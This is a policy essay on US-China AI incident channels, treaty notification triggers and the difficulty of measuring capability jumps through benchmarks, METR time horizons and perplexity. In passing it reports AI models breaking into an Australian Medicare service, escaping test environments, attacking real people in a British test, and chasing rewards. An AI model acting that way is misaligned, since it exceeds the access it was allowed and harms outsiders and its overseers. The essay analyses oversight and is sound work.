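Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent expected discussions on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups to begin within four to eight weeks, but the first official talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump's return to office were planned for mid-September (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Expectations were low, and Paul Triolo, an analyst at a consultancy, thought the two sides would try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

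On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).

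After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The White House published a *Fact Sheet* (2026), which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh among its eight items.

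| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The difference in names probably reflects Trump's taste. He thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and wants all US documents to use "super intelligence". But the difference could matter in a dispute. If a fairly simple program crashed a stock exchange, China could call it an AI incident and the United States could answer that no super intelligence was involved.

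The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, thought this emphasis on working-level contact could make stability between the countries more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)).

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He warned that "our interests will not always coincide". The Chinese government's public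 summary did not list these areas.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told an American broadcaster that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, adds that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

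The leaders held these meetings during a serious dispute. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that the two sides left their disagreements over chips unresolved. They still planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. That would make four meetings in about seven months, far more than any AI treaty is likely to schedule.

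This is good evidence that rivals can keep talking without a formula, but weaker evidence that they will talk when they need to. The last two meetings were timed to coincide with summits of the Asia-Pacific economies and the G20, which had been arranged long in advance. If an incident happened in February, there might be no summit scheduled around that time.

### What the two governments left open

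Neither government has said publicly which incidents should go through the channel, who will staff it, or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out the first omission on the day of the announcement, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it remained in mid-November.

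Christopher LaRoche made the most direct criticism in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes's summary, he used the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication, and argued that the United States and China lack both shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack, even with a working line of communication between them.

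His argument weakens the case for pure discretion. Officials who decide case by case still need some shared criteria for what counts as a case, even if nobody has to attend a meeting. If American officials expect to hear about every stolen model and Chinese officials report only deaths, the Americans will mistake Chinese silence after a theft for concealment. Gomez and colleagues wrote their criteria partly to give governments a common reference while leaving each free to choose its response.

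The choice of staff matters because the two countries have sent different kinds of people to talks before. At their first AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the American delegation consisted of technical experts and the Chinese one included political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this "a mismatch". According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the delegations differed because the Chinese government saw the talks mostly as a way to stabilise the relationship, while the American government saw them as specialised work on AI risk.

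The Treasury leads for the United States in 2026, whereas the National Security Council and the State Department led in 2024. The channel will need somebody who can tell at any hour whether a model is copying itself. A finance ministry has few such people, though it has good contacts with the Chinese economic officials who negotiate over tariffs.

The most important gap for a treaty is the lack of a rule on what must follow an alert. The September texts establish at most the beginnings of a duty to notify, and no duty to meet or to act. They set no deadline for sending a warning and no duty to answer one.

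### Two designs for the missing parts

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, have proposed ways to fill these gaps. Elmgren and Koh made the simpler proposal in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published between the May and September summits. The channel would be bilateral and voluntary, carry only factual, technical information, and not be useful for assigning blame or collecting intelligence. Elmgren and Koh call their recommendations provisional.

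They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". The cause might be a malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels.

Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department as host for the American side, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices about nuclear weapons and missiles. That centre has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy, and an AI version could keep the diplomat but take its deputy from CAISI. In China the Foreign Ministry could work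 with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and checks models before release. Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts first.

They take seriously the worry that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They answer that neither side can bargain this way if both think they need the channel, and they see signs that both do. Claude Mythos alarmed officials and experts in both countries, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

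In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a larger body modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude from its history that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The subgroups would define AI incidents, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and consult after an incident to review it.

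| Open question | Elmgren and Koh's channel | Godek and Elmgren's dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count | Sudden ones that need an urgent, large-scale response | Officials would agree on definitions |
| Who takes part | Diplomats and AI regulators | Appointed representatives and specialist subgroups |
| Contact in quiet times | Regular non-emergency exchanges | Regular meetings |
| What follows an alert | Nothing compulsory | Consultation and review |

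The consultation after an incident is the closest either design comes to a convening trigger. If the two governments agreed that it had to begin within, say, 14 days of a notification, they would in effect have a trigger, and they would have reached it through a dialogue that both already valued. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting even smaller, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information (EconoTimes).

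But the simpler proposal's definition is too narrow for early warning. During the British test of July 2026, models attacked real people, but a maintainer refused the malicious code, so nobody needed an urgent, large-scale response. The definition would therefore not have required a notice. Elmgren and Koh also want routine exchanges alongside the emergency notices, and near-misses might come up there, but only if the side that had one chose to mention it.

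### Calls that went unanswered

Governments first set up hotlines because diplomatic messages travelled too slowly. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by telegraph, and the ambassador could only hope that the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963. Ruhl recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) that leaders later used it to try to calm several crises, including the Six-Day War.

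The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008, but both lines have a poor public record.

| Year | Crisis | What happened on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
| 2001 | Collision of US and Chinese aircraft near Hainan | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
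| 2020 | Chinese fears of a surprise US attack | The top US general reportedly used the military line to reassure his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China left the military line dormant |
| 2023 | Chinese balloon over the United States | China left the military line dormant |

The table may make the lines look worse than they are. Most crisis communications are classified, as Ruhl notes, and a government has more reason to tell the press about a call that went unanswered than about one that worked. Even so, in all four failures one country had just done something that the other regarded as an outrage, and silence was a way of showing anger. In 2020, by contrast, the Chinese military wanted to hear what the American general had to say.

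Elmgren and Koh limit the AI channel's scope to try to keep it on the 2020 side of that divide. Both governments would want to know about a stolen model in the hands of criminals. But officials often cannot tell in the first hours whether an incident is the shared kind or the hostile kind. An AI attack on a Chinese port could be the work of criminals, a runaway agent or the US government. If Chinese officials suspect the US government, they may not pick up when they most need to hear that the attack was an accident.

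Speed is also a problem. A call on the military line requires 48 hours' notice, but in the British test the security staff shut down every run within an hour of the first alert.

A binding duty to meet would probably not have worked better on the day, since a government angry enough to refuse a call could also ignore a treaty. But refusing would then have been a breach and somewhat damaged its reputation. Under a treaty with many parties, the others could also have met without it, which is not possible when there are only two.

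Rivals did sometimes bind themselves to a formula during the Cold War. In 1971, eight years after setting up the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement, which listed events that called for a message, including accidents with nuclear weapons and certain planned missile launches. As supporters of case-by-case judgement would expect, the two governments were in the habit of communicating before they wrote the list. Ruhl proposes a similar agreement for AI that could include advance notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI.

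### Developers see most events first

All of this assumes that a government knows when it has something to report. Usually a company knows first, because the model runs on its computers, the evidence is in its logs, and only its staff can read the model's reasoning from the hours before the event. The victim may notice a break-in but have no way of telling that an AI system was responsible.

The company has several reasons to keep quiet. A report can bring lawsuits, inquiries and headlines, and it may show competitors what the model can do. If nobody was hurt, the company risks little by staying silent, since the law seldom requires companies to report near-misses. An honest company might also spend weeks investigating before reporting, to avoid raising a false alarm. Its government then faces a similar choice about whether to warn a rival state.

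Some incidents are lost at each step. Suppose that developers notice 80% of dangerous incidents and tell their government about half of those, and that the government passes on half of the reports it receives. Other governments would learn of one incident in five (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2). If law and treaty made both kinds of report compulsory and 90% of the reports arrived at each step, the share would rise to about 65%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a voluntary channel between governments is of limited use when reporting by companies is voluntary too. With compulsory reporting, most of the incidents that other governments still missed would be ones that nobody had noticed.

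Gomez and Machado argue that triggers work in practice only if it is clear who has which data at each point after an incident begins. Elmgren and Koh agree that both countries' domestic reporting is underdeveloped, and that poor visibility at home could cause confusion abroad. They would start the channel anyway, because good domestic systems may take too long to build. That is reasonable for a channel, since little is lost if it carries few messages, but it would be riskier for a treaty under which only an incident report could trigger a meeting.

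### OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian service

During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients or clients.

EconoTimes reported the intrusion on 17 November, so OpenAI's account was public by then. Counting from 1 June, the public waited at most 169 days, and possibly far fewer. EconoTimes does not date the steps in between, such as OpenAI noticing the intrusion and telling the Australian government. Those dates would show whether other governments could have learned of it in time.

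The table compares the known dates with the timetable suggested earlier for a cyber tripwire, leaving out the repeat test. It assumes that the intrusion happened on 30 June, that OpenAI noticed it immediately, and that it counted as a triggering event.

| Step | What is known | Under the treaty timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Model enters the service | June 2026 | 30 June |
| Developer tells its government | No date reported | 1 July |
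| Government tells the other parties | No date reported | 3 July |
| Parties meet | No duty to meet | 17 July |
| Public account | 17 November at the latest | – |

On those assumptions, the parties would have met eight days before models began attacking outsiders in the British test. They might have asked evaluators everywhere to check which real systems their models could reach. It is doubtful that anyone would have acted within eight days, but British officials would at least have known the danger was real.

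The case also exposes a weakness of a channel between two countries. The developer was American and the victim was Australian. If the US–China channel had existed in June and the American government had used it, the warning would have gone to Beijing. Australia would have had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill or its own alliance with the United States. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks other countries may set up similar notification mechanisms, but bilateral channels would still not cover countries that had no agreement with each other. A treaty could require notice to every party, starting with the country whose systems the model had entered.

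A treaty should also require each notification to include the date of the event, the date of its discovery and the date of the first report to a government. Without these dates, nobody can tell whether a company was slow to detect an intrusion or knew about it and delayed reporting it, and the two failures call for different remedies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work within a company could shorten these delays. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but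 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

They would mainly help by noticing things. If they had been in the building earlier, they might have found Anthropic's January incident before August. They would also give an employee who finds something alarming someone to tell besides a manager.

But both arrangements cover what evaluators may publish, not whom they may warn, which a treaty would have to specify. Delaying a research report for a few weeks at a company's request may be harmless, but in an emergency the same delay would use up all the time a trigger was meant to provide. The evaluators also depend on the company to keep inviting them, and the two announcements cover only two American developers. Chinese officials would have little reason to treat a report from METR as neutral, and American officials would want comparable evaluations inside Chinese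 laboratories.

A treaty could deal with the first problem by requiring each party to let embedded evaluators report a triggering event directly to its national authority within a day, regardless of any contract terms on publication. The company could still protect trade secrets in the public version. But the government could withhold the news from the other parties, so the deadline for telling them would still be necessary.

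### The European Commission's inquiries

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able, on its own initiative, to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. According to The Next Web, by mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after the companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

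These inquiries show that a government can question a foreign developer without waiting for a warning from the developer's own government. Under a treaty, a party with a large market could also learn of an event from the company and notify the other parties, even if the company's home government preferred to say nothing.

The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. The intrusion in Australia happened during internal training and evaluation, so if they are right, the exemption could cover the stage when the developer is the only witness. A treaty could avoid this problem by requiring notice whenever an AI system enters an outsider's computers without permission, even if the developer hasn't released the system.

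A formal investigation would also come far too late to warn anybody about the incident that prompted it. One that opened in December would begin about six months after the June intrusion, and investigators would then need time to gather evidence. The prospect of a fine may still make companies report the next incident sooner, provided that the penalty for hiding it is clearly worse than the consequences of disclosing it.

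## Whether a capability jump can be measured well enough to bind governments

An inspector with access to the logs can establish whether an AI agent entered somebody else's computers. It is harder to establish that a model has become dangerously capable, because the answer depends on which tests people choose and how they run them. Counting training compute instead would not solve the problem. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that led the field, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

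To show that a model has crossed a fixed level of capability, the parties need a scale that means the same thing for years and a score accurate enough to place the model above or below that level. The measurement fails if the test becomes too easy, somebody recalculates the scale, or the testers do not get the model to do its best. To show a departure from trend, the parties also need a record of past scores and a curve fitted to them, and they may disagree about both.

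### Tests that fill up

A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, usually by the percentage it gets right. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

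That took 14 months. A treaty trigger set at 50% when the tier launched would have worked once. If the parties reviewed their thresholds only every three years, they would then have spent another 22 months with a test that could no longer measure further progress.

A test also hides progress once models score close to the maximum. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. A treaty with a threshold of 95% would never have obliged the parties to meet. The two models are only 3.8 points apart on MMLU, but Epoch AI puts them 11.6 points apart on its Capabilities Index, which is about ten months of progress at the index's rate of 14 points a year.

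Many benchmarks have unnoticed faults. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a review of eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Negotiators who picked a well-known test without such a check would risk choosing a flawed one.

### Many tests on one scale

Composite measures deal with saturation by combining easy tests and hard ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a mathematics index that Epoch AI put on the same scale as its Capabilities Index. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

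1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises that to 73%, and another unit to 88%. Because every question sits on the same scale, analysts can compare two models that took different tests. When models exhaust the easy questions, the hard ones still separate them, provided that somebody keeps writing hard ones.

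The points have no natural meaning. Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a diplomat cannot tell from a score of 166 what a model can do. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By 23 October, Epoch AI had raised Fable 5.1's score to 166. If Fable 5.1 had been the only model near a treaty threshold of 165, that revision would have obliged the parties to meet even though nobody had built anything new.

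The error ranges are wide compared with the pace of progress. In Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152, with a range of 149 to 157. At 14 points a year, the range for GPT-5.2 covers about seven months of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI changed its statistical model to get better-justified error ranges and to compare models directly. The change makes the ranges easier to trust, but not necessarily narrower.

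A bigger difficulty for a treaty is that Anthropic and Epoch AI each calculate their own version of the index. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 a score of 174.6, about 9 to 11 points above Epoch AI's. If the treaty level were 170, the model would be above it by Anthropic's calculation and below it by Epoch AI's. According to 机器之心, Anthropic also tested Claude models with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public. That is reasonable for a company tracking its own progress, but a Chinese or British official would want every company's models tested with the same settings.

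A single number also doesn't show which abilities have grown. Using only the mathematics benchmarks, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170. On software engineering, it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A party worried about cyberattacks would care more about the software score and might not want to wait for the average to change.

### Task length and its margin of error

METR, the evaluation organisation, uses a measure that is easier to explain than an index score. Its "time horizon" is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. A minister can understand what it means for a model to do a week's work.

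Capability jumps are hard to measure precisely. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks, that the human times for many of these were guesses, and that the best models could already do nearly all the tasks in the set. Tasks were already scarce for the frontier models of 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 covered the range from one to four hours, where those models were improving.

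METR has since added longer tasks. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in the full title of METR's own report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

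Such errors can cause models to reach a treaty's threshold months before or after the parties expect. Suppose that task length doubles every four months and that the estimate may be wrong by a factor of two either way. A model is measured at 20 hours today, and the parties must meet when a model reaches 80. That is two doublings away, so they expect to meet in eight months. But models will reach 80 hours in four months if the true length today is already 40 hours, and in twelve months if it is only 10.

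| True task length today | Doublings needed to reach 80 hours | Months until the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1 | 4 |
| 20 hours (as measured) | 2 | 8 |
| 10 hours | 3 | 12 |

The date of the crossing is therefore uncertain by four months each way. A new model takes the lead every 49 days, so about five would do so in those eight months. That uncertainty is awkward for a meeting but probably tolerable. It is much worse for Opus 4.6, whose interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a factor of about 12, or 3.6 doublings, which makes the whole window about 15 months long.

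Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off somewhere among tasks that take weeks. If it does, a modest improvement could let a model complete much longer tasks and so look like an enormous jump.

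### What counts as the trend

A rule about departures from trend depends on which curve the parties call the trend. In a study of acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of progress, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures, including Epoch AI's own index and METR's time horizon. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, but several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

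The choice of trend can determine whether a capability jump counts as a departure. The arrival of reasoning models departed from a straight-line trend, but even explosive progress could fit a hyperbola. A government that wanted to avoid a meeting would have a respectable statistical argument for using the hyperbola.

The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, possibly because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their efforts, so they are not independent evidence of a general rise in ability.

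Departures from a trend also tend to become clear only afterwards. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that progress on its index had accelerated by 90% in April 2024, some 20 months earlier. For METR's time horizon, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The parties might have agreed that progress had accelerated, but not on when or by how much.

Even specialists have misjudged how fast AI models' time horizons grow. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to about 3.5, according to *METR Time Horizons*. At the slower rate, time horizons would take 26 months to grow from 12 hours to 160 hours, a working month. At the faster rate, they would take 13. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By November it had already reached around 40 hours,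 a working week.

The newest scores would have triggered the rule suggested earlier, which requires a meeting if a score rises 7 points above a trend of 14 points a year. Anthropic's unreleased models went from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November on the company's version of the index, a rise of 10.5 points. The trend implies a rise of 3.5 points in three months, so the excess was exactly 7.

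But Anthropic's version rises faster than Epoch AI's. It puts Fable 5.1, from August 2026, 25.6 points above OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, a rise of about 19 points a year. On that trend, the models should have gained 4.8 points in three months. They gained 5.7 points more than that, so the parties would not have had to meet. Outsiders could not have checked either result before Anthropic published the figures on 4 December.

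A similar disagreement followed the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Some analysts thought Anthropic's figures showed a break in the trend. The writer Benjamin Todd noted that outsiders thought the model was on trend according to Epoch AI's index, and that Anthropic's version of the index probably used more benchmarks.

### The proposal to use perplexity

Perplexity would avoid benchmarks altogether. A language model spends the first stage of its training, called pretraining, learning to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicts text that it has not seen before:

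perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N* )

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of −ln *p* is 1.39, so the perplexity is *e*<sup>1.39</sup>, or 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Lower values of both perplexity and loss mean better predictions.

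In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures, accepting that they would help its competitors. On a test text drawn from OpenAI's code, GPT-4o has a log-perplexity of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November has 0.732. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

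Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, included the idea in a wider proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the suggested measure is perplexity. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismisses this as a fancy way of setting no limits. He is partly right, because the limits would keep moving. A more basic problem is that perplexity does not measure ability relative to people, so nobody can tell from a value of 0.70 whether a model is better than a human chemist or hacker.

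Still, perplexity has advantages as a trigger for meetings. It saturates more slowly than a benchmark, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model may pick up dangerous habits. The parties could therefore meet when a model was only half trained.

A perplexity trigger, however, would have missed most of the rise in capability between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, including the arrival of reasoning models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between the two models, which were released almost three years apart. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher than GPT-4.

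Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, some seven times faster. If the parties had to meet when log-perplexity reached 0.70, OpenAI would get there from 0.732 in about two and a half months, in February 2027, at the faster rate, but not until the spring of 2028 at the older one. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test text.

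### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

His first objection is that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models are a good example when their ability is measured on Anthropic's version of the index.

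| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026) also singles out the gap between GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but would give at least as much attention to AI's share of the work of developing new models.

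Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a perplexity limit would miss. He compared 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, against 13.3 points for the best such models overall, or 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, models at a perplexity limit left unchanged for two years would be 14 points more capable at the end than at the start.

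Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure. They could, for example, alter the last part of pretraining to make the loss look worse without making the finished model less capable. Customers do not buy models for their loss, so this would barely affect sales, whereas a company that wanted a worse score on ability tests would have to sell a worse product or lie. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity no matter how capable it was.

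This objection holds even when the only consequence is a meeting, because spoiling a perplexity score takes little effort, unlike splitting a training run across several sites. The parties would need to inspect the model's training, or at least have someone other than the developer run the measurement.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, its larger models misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested. A duty to meet would put much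 less pressure on companies to shift to smaller models, since they could go on pretraining.

Another practical problem is that perplexity depends on how a company cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −ln *p* of 100, but one cuts it into 50 tokens and the other into 100. The first has a log-perplexity of 2 and the second has a log-perplexity of 1. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy. Ivanov's study supports them. He removed the effect of tokens, used text more recent than any the models had seen, and got much the same answer from web pages, code and other material.

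Kaplan is right that perplexity cannot measure what a finished model can do, so it would make a poor limit on development. Pachocki is right that it gives early warning, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan would keep loss for that purpose, alongside tests of the trained model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a record of how far AI speeds up AI research. The two men disagree about using perplexity to limit development much more than they would about using it to call a meeting.

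### From a score to a danger

None of these general measures shows that a model can do anything dangerous. The parties need dangerous-capability tests to show that, and the tests have to be valid (they measure the danger people care about) and reliable (a repeat gives the same result).

A high test score can exaggerate what a model does in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them were at the top of its index. Tests also leave out the suspicious staff, broken equipment and police that attackers have to deal with.

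Scores can also understate the danger. In the British test of July 2026, a count of the simulated networks that models broke into would not have recorded their attacks on real people. A model with a mediocre score may also be enough help for an attacker who already has most of the skills.

Reliability is easier to calculate. Under the cyber tripwire suggested earlier, the parties must meet if a model succeeds on 4 of 20 simulated networks. The table shows the chance that a model with a given true success rate reaches that threshold, both on this test and on a larger one that keeps the threshold at 20%.

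| True success rate | Chance of 4 or more out of 20 | Chance of 20 or more out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 59% | 54% |
| 30% | 89% | 99% |

A model well below the line would cause a meeting about one time in eight with the small test, and almost never with the large one. A model exactly on the line would cause a meeting about half the time with either test. These figures assume that results on different networks are independent, but a model that fails on one network will probably fail on similar ones, so real tests are less reliable than this.

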